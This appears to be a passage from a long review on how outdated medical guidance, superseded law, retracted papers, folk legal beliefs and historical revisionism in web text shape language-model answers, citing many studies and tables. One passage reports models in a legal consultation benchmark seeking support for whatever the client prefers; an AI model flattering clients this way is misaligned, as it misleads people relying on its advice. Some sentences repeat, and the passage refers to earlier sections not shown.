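| Model | Answers that gave the old verdict | F1 against old verdicts | F1 against new verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 |
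| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 29.3 | 33.2 |

Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 scored better against the new verdicts than against the old ones, and Mistral scored almost the same on both, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge.

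Guessing would also produce similar results, since a model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would give the old one a third of the time. With 512 questions, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so only DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Mistral gave the old verdict clearly more often than chance.

A cautious model would look outdated even if its training data contained no old reviews. "Not enough information" accounted for 237 of the old verdicts and 160 of the new ones, so a model that always gave that answer would match 46% of the old verdicts and 31% of the new. A model that always answered "supported" would match 30% of the old verdicts and 43% of the new.

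These totals also imply that reviewers switched between "supported" and "refuted" on only 115 questions, or 22%. Every verdict in the set changed, so the 237 questions that began without enough evidence must have moved to one of those two verdicts, and the 160 that ended without enough evidence must have moved from one. A page that called the evidence insufficient in 2011 is less misleading today than one that recommended a treatment reviewers now reject.

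Vladika and colleagues also searched Dolma, which they describe as OLMo 2's training corpus, for the title of every review. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest, as expected from the accumulation argument. But title counts don't show which conclusion people repeat when they cite a review. Cochrane updates also often keep the title of the version they replace, and the count then combines mentions of both versions.

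A later test had more favourable results. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from successive versions of clinical guidelines. The options were the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". All 14 models chose the current recommendation far more often than the outdated one. GPT-5 chose the current one 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%, while Llama 3.1 8B chose them 55% and 25%.

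Each question included the year of the newest guideline, which ordinary users rarely give. When the questions included the year of the older guideline instead, the models' accuracy fell to between a quarter and just over half of its previous level. The older advice has had longer to spread, so a simple count of pages would not predict this drop.

Two other results do fit the accumulation argument. Accuracy was lower for more recent guidelines, and it declined gradually instead of dropping suddenly at each model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training text. Every model also chose the outdated option more often than the two other wrong answers combined, although this may be because a recommendation that doctors once followed looks more plausible than an invented one.

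Models sometimes give an old fact even when they have learned its replacement. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines facts for which a model could produce the newer version if the prompt included a time cue. The four open models tested still preferred the older version in 4% to 10% of these cases.

Tests of what models know also go out of date. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model further on current cancer guidelines. Its accuracy on current lung cancer cases rose from 45% to 58%, but its score on the lung cancer questions in MedGUIDE, an older test, fell from 33% to 23% because most of that test's answer key follows guidance that doctors have abandoned. On MedGUIDE's liver cancer questions, where the guidance hasn't changed, its score rose from 63% to 82%.

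### When the new guidance is in the prompt

If old training text were the only problem, giving a model the current guideline should solve it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues tested this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), using ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 changes to clinical recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for the current recommendation. GPT-5 graded the answers, and two clinicians rated a sample of 300.

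| | Noticed the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the main test model | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 300 answers | 92.3% | 79.3% | 52.0% |

Every model detected changes more often than it fully applied them. This gap matters for patients because the clinicians judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically wrong.

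Most of the gap has causes other than outdated advice, though. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers contained outdated content. More often, they left something out, such as a condition that decides which patients should get a treatment. Nearly a third of the guideline changes added advice where the earlier guideline had none, so there was no old claim to repeat. When Zeng and colleagues told the model to put the new evidence first, outdated content fell to 4.3% of answers, but the share that fully applied the change hardly moved.

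Old advice remained in about 11% of answers when a guideline had only changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3% when it had added a new one. Because the prompt contained both versions of the guideline, these figures don't measure how much old text in the training corpus contributed.

Outside such a test, a model has to find the current guideline itself, and its search can return old pages. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports cases in which a model answered correctly from memory but incorrectly after retrieving outdated documents. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of search tools. One raised its accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 percentage points, and the other lowered it by 3.2. In one of the failures they examined, the model had found the right guideline along with other pages that may have contradicted it.

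### Repealed statutes and overruled decisions

Courts and legislatures change the law on known dates, but the old decisions stay in the public record. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) found that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite a provision that parliament has since amended or repealed. For the Supreme Court, the share was 67%.

In one of these cases, a woman died without a husband, children, living parents or a named beneficiary. In 2014 the Supreme Court refused her sister a payment from the social security fund, because the statute's list of heirs didn't include siblings. A 2015 amendment added them. A web page reporting the decision is still accurate about 2014 but would mislead someone whose sister died last year.

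Many amendments change only the wording. Akarajaradwong and colleagues built a test from such cases and gave 13 models either the law in force at the time or today's text. Among the items with amended law, the rule changed in 428 and only the wording changed in 331. Reading the wrong version lowered the models' scores by 0.45 points out of 10 on the first group and did not lower them on the second. The 50.7% therefore overstates how many decisions would now give a reader the wrong rule.

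Models apply superseded statutes when they have no access to the new ones. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested two models on 115 questions about German provisions that changed after the models' training data ended. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email, a form of objection that has been valid only since January 2025. Without a search tool, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Neither gave fully correct reasoning for any of them, so the right outcomes may have been lucky guesses on questions with only two possible answers. Given the statutes in force on the relevant date, both models reached the right outcome on at least 83%.

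The same researchers also asked newer models about events governed by an earlier version of the law, such as a blood test that a police officer ordered in March 2017, months before the law changed to allow such tests without a judge. On questions about a single provision, the three models reached the right outcome from memory in 35% to 50% of cases. Prior and colleagues suspect that models favour the current rule, though they describe their evidence as mixed. If they are right, a model can apply either an outdated rule or one that was not yet in force, depending on when the events happened.

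There is less evidence on overruled decisions. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the opinions in which the US Supreme Court overruled its own earlier cases and asked them to name the overruled cases. The best model got 73% completely right. This tests whether a model can read a long opinion. It doesn't measure how often models rely on overruled cases from memory, or how many web pages still cite those cases as good law.

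An older experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of memorised text. *BLT* (2023) put a section of the US Code with a small but important change into the prompt, then asked for the text of that section. In 17 of 1,000 trials, Claude 2.1 returned the original wording, presumably from its training data.

### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper for serious errors or misconduct, citations of it elsewhere remain until someone changes them. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. Editors had added 52% of them before the retraction and another 20% afterwards without a warning. These citations lasted a median of 3.7 years before an editor removed them or added a visible note.

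Wikipedia editors were slower to correct citations of retracted papers that researchers had cited often. They were faster when a program called RetractionBot had flagged the citation. Most websites have neither such a program nor volunteers who check references, so retracted findings probably last longer there.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted wide attention online. The journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Without web access, the models wrongly described 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted. They called only about 0.1% of sound articles retracted, so they were not answering at random.

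Some of the failures may come from how Thelwall worded the question. The models often replied that the text didn't mention a retraction, which suggests they had only searched the abstract for a notice. Thelwall also didn't ask them about the papers' subjects. A model that doesn't recognise a superconductivity paper as retracted might still describe the field correctly.

### A claim that went out of date in a day

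Medical advice usually changes over several years, as trials accumulate and guideline panels meet. The status of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, changed almost at once. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

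Until then, every textbook, encyclopaedia and lecture note that called the hypothesis unproved was right. In a corpus collected in October 2026, the support ratio for "the Riemann hypothesis is an open problem" would be close to 100%, and the most reliable sources would state it most consistently. A model trained on that corpus will describe the problem as open, however carefully its developers chose the pages.

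Only statements about the hypothesis's status became outdated. Explanations of the hypothesis are still correct, and so are the many theorems that assume it, though mathematicians can now drop the assumption.

The new claim may also catch up faster than in the worked example. A famous proof produces a burst of news instead of a steady 1,500 pages a year, and no specialist has a reason to defend the old answer. But few people will correct old lecture notes. Date labels might help a model trained on both kinds of page reconcile them by showing which came later. Because the exact date of the change is known, researchers could count both claims in each monthly crawl from now on and measure how long the old one stays more common.

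## Where do popular beliefs about law go wrong?

Some web pages about law are wrong because the law has since changed, but many popular beliefs about law were never correct in the place where people hold them. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) uses the term *folk jurisprudence* for research into how lay people's understanding of legal concepts differs from lawyers'. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of the public.

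Mistaken beliefs about dismissal from work are among the best documented. In most of the United States, private-sector workers without a union or a fixed-term contract work "at will", which means their employer may fire them for any reason or none, with a few exceptions such as racial discrimination. In *Bargaining with Imperfect Information*, Kim (1997) described eight firings to 337 people who were claiming unemployment benefits in St. Louis, Missouri, and asked whether each was lawful, assuming no contract or discrimination was involved.

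| Reason for the firing | Law in Missouri | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The employer dislikes the worker | Lawful | 89% |
| The employer wrongly believes the worker stole, and the worker can prove it | Lawful | 87% |
| Someone else will do the job for less | Lawful | 82% |
| The worker told a supervisor about a colleague's theft | Lawful | 79% |
| There is not enough work | Lawful | 19% |
| The worker refused to take part in illegal billing | Unlawful | 10% |
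| The worker reported fire safety violations to the government | Unlawful | 9% |
| The worker performs badly | Lawful | 8% |

The errors closely fit a belief that every firing needs a good reason. Someone who believed this would get exactly half of the questions right, and the average score was 51%, though guessing would produce a similar score. Even when a company's manual said it could dismiss people "at any time, for any reason", 63% of respondents thought it couldn't lawfully replace a worker with a cheaper one.

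Rowell (2017), in *Law, Belief, and Aspiration*, covered more subjects. She asked 869 people in California, Florida, Illinois, Texas, Montana and South Dakota about ten of their own states' laws. According to Brian Tamanaha's review for Jotwell, a site where scholars discuss recent legal research, they were wrong about a third of the time. The error rate was 53% on whether people must report a felony to the police, 45.5% on limits to damages for medical malpractice and 17% on state taxes. Almost two-thirds of Texans and Montanans wrongly thought their state banned texting while driving. (Texas introduced a ban later that year, so the same answer is now correct there.)

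In Rowell's survey, 38% of respondents were wrong about at-will employment, far fewer than in most of Kim's examples. The wording may explain part of the difference, because Rowell asked about the general rule, while Kim described particular firings that most people would consider unfair. A person may know the phrase "at will" and still think that a court would help someone fired out of spite.

In England and Wales, the best-known legal misconception is common-law marriage, the idea that couples who live together for long enough gain the rights of married couples. The UK government's *A fairer end to relationships* (2026) puts belief in it at 47%. It is unclear whether the belief is declining. The Conversation's *Common law marriage a myth nearing its end* gives figures that fall from 56% in 2000 to 51% in 2006 and 46% in 2018. But the University of Exeter's *Almost half of us mistakenly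 believe that common law marriage exists* compares the same 46% with 47% in 2005 and describes the level of belief as largely unchanged.

Pleasence and Balmer (2012), in *Ignorance in Bliss*, tested people's beliefs about specific rights. They told 3,453 people about a couple, John and Sarah. John earned a good salary and Sarah looked after the home. The researchers randomly varied whether the two were married and how long they had been together.

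When the couple had lived together unmarried for ten years before separating, 52% of respondents wrongly thought Sarah would have a good legal claim to financial support from John. When they had been married for ten years, only 65% correctly thought she would. About 108 people answered each version, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. Even so, the answers for the two couples differed much less than Sarah's legal position does.

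Misunderstandings of copyright and patents are harder to classify. Fast, Olson and Mandel (2017), in *Intuitive intellectual property law*, asked 506 American adults to rank four possible reasons for having such laws. Preventing plagiarism came first for 39%, while 21% chose encouraging people to create new work, which lawmakers and legal experts generally regard as the main purpose. People can be mistaken about the purpose of these laws and still know what they forbid.

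Many people think they may copy a work without permission if they credit its creator, but in the United States credit alone doesn't make copying lawful. When Fast and colleagues described someone copying music without permission, 49% of participants said the law should allow it, rising to 67% if the copier gave credit. That question was about what the law should be, but in earlier research by the same team, people also thought credit made copying more acceptable under existing law.

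### Reading the law off what seems fair

The usual explanation is that people who don't know a rule assume it matches their own sense of fairness. The best evidence comes from comparing places with different laws. *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law* (Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith, 2001) surveyed 203 university employees in four states, each of which had at least one unusual criminal law. Wisconsin, for example, requires people to help a crime victim if they can do so safely. Only 36% of Wisconsin respondents thought their state would punish someone who walked past an unconscious mugging victim, compared with 39% of respondents elsewhere.

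Respondents also chose the punishment they personally thought right. In all four cases, that choice predicted what they believed their state's law to be. The actual law had no detectable effect on that belief in three of the four cases.

The exception was a Texas law that allows deadly force to protect property. In the example, a man shot a fleeing burglar to recover stolen goods, and 49% of the Texans expected the state to punish him, compared with 77% of people in the other states. Darley and colleagues suspect that Texans' attitudes shaped the law rather than the reverse, but their data can't confirm this.

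*Norms, learning, and law* (Kim, 1999) extended the St. Louis survey to New York and California. The answers were very similar in all three states, although the states recognise different exceptions to the at-will rule. People who had been fired, or had been responsible for firing others, were no more accurate than anyone else.

Most employers give a reason when they dismiss someone, so a worker may see the fairness rule followed for decades and assume the law requires it. Someone who is fired unfairly and never consults a lawyer doesn't find out that the firing was lawful.

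Even direct contradiction may not correct a false belief about the law. Pleasence and Balmer cite a study of ranchers in Shasta County, California, who believed that a driver who hits a cow on open range always has to pay for it. The ranchers kept this belief even though insurers and courts repeatedly applied a different rule. Pleasence and Balmer suggest that people avoid or discount information about the law when it conflicts with their values and the views of those around them, because the conflict is uncomfortable.

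People's views of what is fair don't fully explain their beliefs about the law. Their wishes predicted their beliefs better than the actual law did on only four of Rowell's ten topics. She also notes that people might instead come to approve of whatever they think the law is. In a 2006 British survey, belief in common-law marriage was 55% among those who thought long-term cohabitants should have the same rights as spouses, but still 44% among those who didn't.

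Some errors even go against most people's idea of fairness. In the story of John and Sarah, 48% of respondents thought that a wife would not automatically inherit any of her husband's savings or belongings if he died without a will. She would, and it is hard to believe that half the population wants widows to get nothing. People may have heard warnings about dying without a will and overestimated the risk.

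If people assume the law matches what they consider fair, many of their errors will appear in web text only as passing remarks, such as "they can't sack you for that". Surveys can't measure how common such remarks are. Law firms, unions and government agencies publish a lot about dismissal, and they may well outnumber the people giving mistaken advice.

### True in one state, false in the next

The statement "Your boss can't fire you just for disliking you" is false in Missouri. It is true for most workers in Montana after a probationary period, because Montana is the only US state where employment at will is not the default.

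Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 accurate pages on this subject, of which 990 explain the rule in at-will states and ten explain Montana's. If many of the pages don't name the state they apply to, a model may still learn the majority rule as the general answer. That answer would be right for a worker in St. Louis but wrong for one in Billings, Montana.

A researcher who ignored jurisdiction in this example would find a support ratio of 1% for the statement, which would make it look like a fringe belief. Calculated separately, the ratios would be 0% for the at-will states and 100% for Montana, both in line with the law. The researcher therefore has to record which jurisdiction each page applies to, as well as whether it supports or contradicts the statement.

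The same thing can happen between countries. English workers gain a right not to be unfairly dismissed after a qualifying period in a job, so the American rule would mislead them too. Kim's respondents in St. Louis held a belief that would have been roughly accurate in England.

A model can avoid this error by identifying the right jurisdiction, but users often don't mention where they live. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested which jurisdiction chatbots assume and found that it depended on the language of the question. They could assume the wrong one and still give an otherwise fluent and plausible answer. Language is a poor guide to location, since a question in Spanish might come from Madrid, Bogotá or Houston, which have different rules on tenancy, tax and divorce.

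### Invented cases and repeated folk law

Much of the early research on models and law concerned errors about specific cases rather than popular beliefs about law. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked four models about randomly chosen US federal court cases, including which judge wrote the opinion and whether the court upheld the earlier decision. The error rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) ranks GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 between those two.

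The models were more accurate about the Supreme Court than about trial courts. They also tended to do better on cases from the federal circuits that include New York and California than on those from the middle of the country. People may write more about prominent courts, which could explain both results, but the study didn't count training documents. The models also often accepted false premises. If asked why a judge had dissented, they might give a reason even though the judge had agreed with the majority.

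These models are several generations old, so their error rates are of historical interest, but models still invent law. *LEXam* (2025), a test based on 340 law exams, lists references to non-existent laws and court decisions among the most frequent failures. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions in the written part, and some of the statutes they cited didn't exist.

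A language model may be repeating a mistaken belief that thousands of people share when it tells a Missouri worker that firing someone out of dislike is illegal. An invented court case is a different kind of error, because nobody believed in the case before the model produced it. The model has learned what a citation looks like but not which ones are real. Checking citations against a database would catch the invented case but not the popular belief, which often comes with no citation.

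Tests of legal knowledge rarely cover folk beliefs. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that datasets for testing accuracy come mainly from law exams and from tasks in which a model predicts a court's decision. Current models do well on some of these. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% of 305 multiple-choice questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 86.9% and GPT-5.4 85.9%.

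The same three models scored between 0.43 and 0.45 out of 1 for correctness on questions that required a written answer. The scores come from an automatic comparison with reference answers, so they don't mean that more than half of the answers were wrong. Still, multiple-choice results are a weak guide to how a model would advise someone who describes a problem in everyday words and doesn't say which country it concerns.

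*Place Matters* (2025) cites surveys from Czechia, the UK and California that found more people are using chatbots for personal legal matters.

*DLawBench* (2026) comes closer to that situation by testing models in multi-turn consultations. Its list of errors includes treating everyday or managerial terms as legal ones, and looking for legal support for whatever the client prefers instead of testing the claim. In one example, a model treats a payslip entry as a promise to pay. These errors resemble folk law, but a model can make them by telling clients what they want to hear, without having learned a mistaken rule from its training data.

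TruthfulQA has some questions about law, but no recent test seems to check whether models repeat the misconceptions that surveys have documented.

### Which legal claims to count first

There also appears to be no published count of how often a training corpus supports or rejects a legal misconception. The closest figure is from Fast and colleagues, who report that by January 2017, more than six million YouTube videos carried a message such as "no copyright infringement intended". People seem to add it because they believe it protects them, but it generally doesn't. A folk belief can therefore shape a very large amount of online text without anyone stating it as a rule. The figure doesn't measure how many pages correct the belief, or how much of this text has reached a model.

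Researchers could adapt the method used for medical claims, with an added label for jurisdiction. The table suggests five claims to start with.

| Claim | A place where it is wrong | Where it is right, or nearly right |
|---|---|---|
| An employer needs a good reason to fire someone | Missouri | Montana, after probation |
| Couples who live together for long enough gain the rights of married couples | England and Wales | New Zealand, for dividing most property after three years |
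| Giving credit makes copying lawful | United States | Anywhere, if the owner has licensed the work on that condition |
| Nobody has to help a stranger in danger | Wisconsin, for crime victims | Most US states |
| Undercover police officers must identify themselves if asked | United States | – |

The claim about undercover police would be a useful comparison because it is wrong throughout the United States. If models handled it well but did badly on the first four claims, differences between jurisdictions would be a more likely cause of the errors than a general weakness in law.

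Researchers could ask a model about each claim with and without naming the jurisdiction. They could also ask both directly and with a question that assumes the claim is true, such as "How many years do we have to live together before we're common-law married?"

Common-law marriage is the most practical place to begin. Its distinctive name is easy to search for, and British surveys have tracked belief in it since 2000, so researchers could compare the text with public opinion. They would need to decide how to treat pages that use the term without explaining it. In 2012, Pleasence and Balmer found that the insurance comparison site Confused.com offered "common law" as a marital status. Listing it as an option implies that the status is real without stating so directly.

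The right answer may also change. In June 2026 the UK government proposed giving some financial rights on separation to cohabiting couples who have lived together for at least three years or have a child together. It also proposed letting qualifying partners inherit automatically when there is no will. The separation rights would be narrower than those of married couples, so common-law marriage would still be a myth. But if Parliament passes the reforms, thousands of pages that now correctly warn cohabitants they have no such rights will become outdated.

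## Which accounts of history does web text get wrong?

A web page can depart from historians' consensus by repeating a popular myth, such as one that credits a discovery to the wrong person, or a narrative that a government or political movement promotes. A page that takes one side of a question on which historians disagree does not contradict a consensus.

No one seems to have published a count of how often any historical myth occurs in a training corpus, so most of the evidence comes from tests of models.

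### How elimination came to bear Gauss's name

The German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss (1777–1855) did not invent Gaussian elimination, though the name textbooks use suggests that he did. School pupils learn the method as a way to solve simultaneous equations, subtracting multiples of one equation from another until only one unknown remains.

Gauss did not invent Gaussian elimination, and he called the method "common". Isaac Newton had described it long before, in notes he had not wanted published, according to Grcar (2009), *How Ordinary Elimination Became Gaussian Elimination*. Gauss's name became associated with the method because professional computers (people who did calculations for a living) adopted a notation he had devised for his own work. The method is also far older than Newton. It appears in the *Nine Chapters*, an ancient Chinese text, and the earliest example yet found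 in Europe dates from 1560, according to *Review of The Chinese Roots of Linear Algebra by Roger Hart* (2011).

The myth that Gauss discovered Gaussian elimination does little harm, since a student who believes it can still solve the equations. But it would be hard to count in a corpus, because every page that uses the term "Gaussian elimination" links Gauss to the method, while hardly any state that he discovered it. A stance classifier would label most of them neutral.

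In 1996 Keith Luoma published a quiz of nine questions about mathematical results with misleading names. A researcher later tried the quiz on ChatGPT 3.5, which gave the expected wrong answer to five of them.

| Result | ChatGPT 3.5's answer | The quiz's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cramer's rule | Gabriel Cramer | Colin Maclaurin |
| Gaussian elimination | Gauss, early 19th century | Some 1,800 years before Gauss |
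| Horner's method | William Horner | Chin Chiu Shao, in a simple form |
| Simpson's rule | Thomas Simpson, 1743 | James Gregory, 1668 |
| Taylor series | Brook Taylor, 1715 | James Gregory |

The wording of the questions probably affected ChatGPT's answers. "Who discovered Cramer's rule?" suggests the wrong answer, Cramer. When asked "Did Pascal discover the Pascal triangle?", which hints that he may not have, ChatGPT correctly replied that mathematicians in China and Persia had known the triangle earlier.

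One of the quiz's answers is also open to dispute. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) states that Maclaurin published Cramer's rule in 1748, two years before Cramer. *An earlier date for "Cramer's rule"* (2000) cites a 1729 manuscript in which Maclaurin solved three equations and indicated a strategy for four. But *Cramer's Rule Is Due to Cramer* (Kosinski, 2001) defends the traditional name. Who deserves credit may depend on whether a few small cases amount to a general rule. If that question is excluded, ChatGPT repeated a popular error on four of the other eight questions.

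### Newer tests of who gets the credit

Models have also repeated misattributed quotations. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) tested a method that adjusts a model's internal activity to make its answers more truthful. Before the adjustment, the model attributed "I cannot tell a lie" to George Washington, though the author Mason Locke Weems wrote the line. Afterwards, it answered that there was no evidence Washington had said it. The model attributed a well-known saying about insanity to Albert Einstein both before and after the adjustment. In *REAL* (2025), a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered without any such adjustment that there was no evidence the saying was Einstein's. These single examples don't show how common such errors are.

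In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims, and collected 75,896 answers in 12 languages. Only 4.6% of the answers presented one claimant as settled fact and mentioned no rival. The share was 11.2% when the question named no one ("Who invented X?") and 3.1% when it named two claimants.

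The share also varied between inventions. It was 23.6% for insulin and 10% for the aeroplane, but under 1% for radio and zero for calculus. Most of these questions have no single right answer, so the results measure how often models leave out a rival claimant rather than how often they credit the wrong person.

### Jasenovac on Croatian Wikipedia

Jasenovac was the third-largest concentration camp in Europe during the Second World War. The Ustasha, a fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state, ran the camp. Across the country, the regime killed hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. Parts of the Croatian far right still glorify the Ustasha.

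From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia and blocked editors who objected to its far-right bias. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reports that between 2017 and 2020 its article on Jasenovac called the site a "collection and labor camp". The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a "concentration and extermination camp". The Croatian article also gave equal weight to historians' estimates of the number of victims and the much lower estimates of known denialists.

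By 2020, many of the administrators had lost their positions, largely because of volunteer editors. New models may still be trained on the old article, because outdated versions of Wikipedia pages remain in Common Crawl for years, though nobody appears to have checked whether this one is there. A filter that favours Wikipedia as a reliable source would keep it.

Counting all languages together could easily miss such a case. Suppose a corpus contains 100 Croatian pages about Jasenovac, 70 of which describe it only as a labour camp, and 900 accurate pages in other languages. The support ratio for that description would be 7% overall but 70% in Croatian.

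### What HistoricalMisinfo measures

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested five models on their dataset HistoricalMisinfo, which covers 500 events in 45 countries and regions. For each event, the dataset pairs a factual account with a revisionist one that a government or movement has promoted. One example is the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded and contaminated villages in the Urals. Soviet officials either said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

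A language model wrote 11 kinds of prompt about each event, including a plain question and requests for a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer was closer to the factual account. In a second round, the prompts pushed for the revisionist version, for example by asking the model to defend a country against false accusations.

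| Model | Not aligned with the factual account, neutral prompts | Not aligned, revisionism requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The figures for requested revisionism measure compliance. A model that writes a patriotic speech on request may still give the factual account when someone asks what happened. GPT-4.1-mini had the same training in both rounds, so the rise from 11.5% to 80.7% came from the change in the prompts. The result still matters to anyone worried about people using models to produce propaganda.

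Under neutral prompts, few answers endorsed the revisionist account outright. These made up 0.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual answers and 4.2% of Mistral's, or roughly 0.1% and 1.3% of all their answers. Much more often, the models softened or left out the worst facts, or gave the factual and revisionist accounts equal weight.

Some of these failures may come from the task. Museum labels and social media posts, which leave little room for detail, had some of the highest failure rates. So did debate arguments, for which the prompt asked for both sides. One prompt asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957 without naming Kyshtym, and the model invented a dam breach. That answer is false, but it doesn't repeat the Soviet account of Kyshtym, so it isn't evidence that the model had learned propaganda.

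Ortu and colleagues built the dataset without professional historians. They wrote the paired accounts themselves, mostly from English-language or Western academic sources. In one of their published examples, the title dates Guinea's cultural revolution to 1960 but the factual account dates it to 1968, a discrepancy a specialist might have noticed.

The scores also depend on which model judges the answers. One of the three judging models classed 8.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers as non-factual, while another classed 28.2%. When five people rated a sample of 30 answers, the models' majority verdict matched the people's about 86% of the time, with a margin of error of around 13 percentage points because the sample was so small.

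### Counting denial online

The closest thing to a count of falsehoods promoted in online text is about the Holocaust. UNESCO's *History under attack* studied posts in English, French, German and Spanish on five social media platforms. According to the United Nations, researchers collected almost 4,000 posts in June and July 2021, and specialists from the Oxford Internet Institute classified them by hand.

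Morland (2022) reported for Reuters that about half of public Telegram posts about the Holocaust denied or distorted the facts, as did 19% on Twitter, 17% on TikTok, 8% on Facebook and 3% on Instagram. Among German-language posts on Telegram, the figure was 80%.

These figures come from social media, so they don't give a support ratio for web text as a whole. A corpus also contains museum sites, encyclopaedias and history books, which could give a very different balance.

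Researchers could count outright denial in a corpus with the method Jia and colleagues used for medical claims. A softened account is harder to find because every statement in it may be true. A page about Kyshtym that mentions "an accident at a Soviet plant" neither supports nor rejects the official story. To find such accounts, researchers could list the central facts of an event, such as the explosion, the contamination and the concealment, and record how many each page includes.

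### How many people lived in the Roman Empire?

Hauser, Kondor and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* that historians' estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population range from 50 million to over 150 million. The estimates differ partly because historians don't agree on whether the census of 28 BCE, which recorded about four million citizens, included women and children. If it counted only adult men, the citizen population was several times larger.

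If 80% of the pages in a corpus put the peak at about 60 million, that shows only which estimate is popular. If a model always answers "60 million", its users can't tell from the answer that the figure is disputed.

Balance is appropriate here, but it was a fault in the Croatian article on Jasenovac. A classifier can't distinguish the two cases by wording alone, because both kinds of page present competing estimates. Distinguishing them requires knowing whether historians disagree among themselves or only with deniers. HistoricalMisinfo counts false balance as a failure, so its scores depend on whether its creators correctly identified which questions are settled.

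### Does history change with the language of the question?

In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) gave 13 models 14 statements about Romania's past in Romanian, English, Hungarian and Russian. They consulted a medieval historian on the wording and asked the models for a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 10 and a short essay.

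In every language, the models almost always agreed on whether the Ottoman Empire had to some degree absorbed the Romanian lands, and on whether Romania's wartime government was responsible for crimes in the Holocaust. They disagreed more on subjects central to national identity. On a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with the overall consensus, the Hungarian answers scored 0.38 on whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918. The Russian answers scored 0.31 on whether the population and culture of Roman Dacia survived after Rome withdrew, and 0.15 on whether the communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to public welfare were "irrefutable".

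Cocu and colleagues attribute these differences to the training text in each language, but they didn't examine that text. Translation could also play a part. Romanians made up a little over half of Transylvania's population in the 1910 census, so the answer may depend on how strong the Hungarian word for "predominantly" is. Some of the variation is also chance, because when the researchers asked the same question four times in the same language, the models gave the same yes or no every time in only 75% to 81% of cases.

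Guey and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the language of a question affects which claimant the answer names. The table shows how often answers named a claimant when the question was in the language associated with that person's claim and when it was in another language.

| Claimant | Associated language | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
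| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Isaac Newton (calculus) | English | 100% | 100% |

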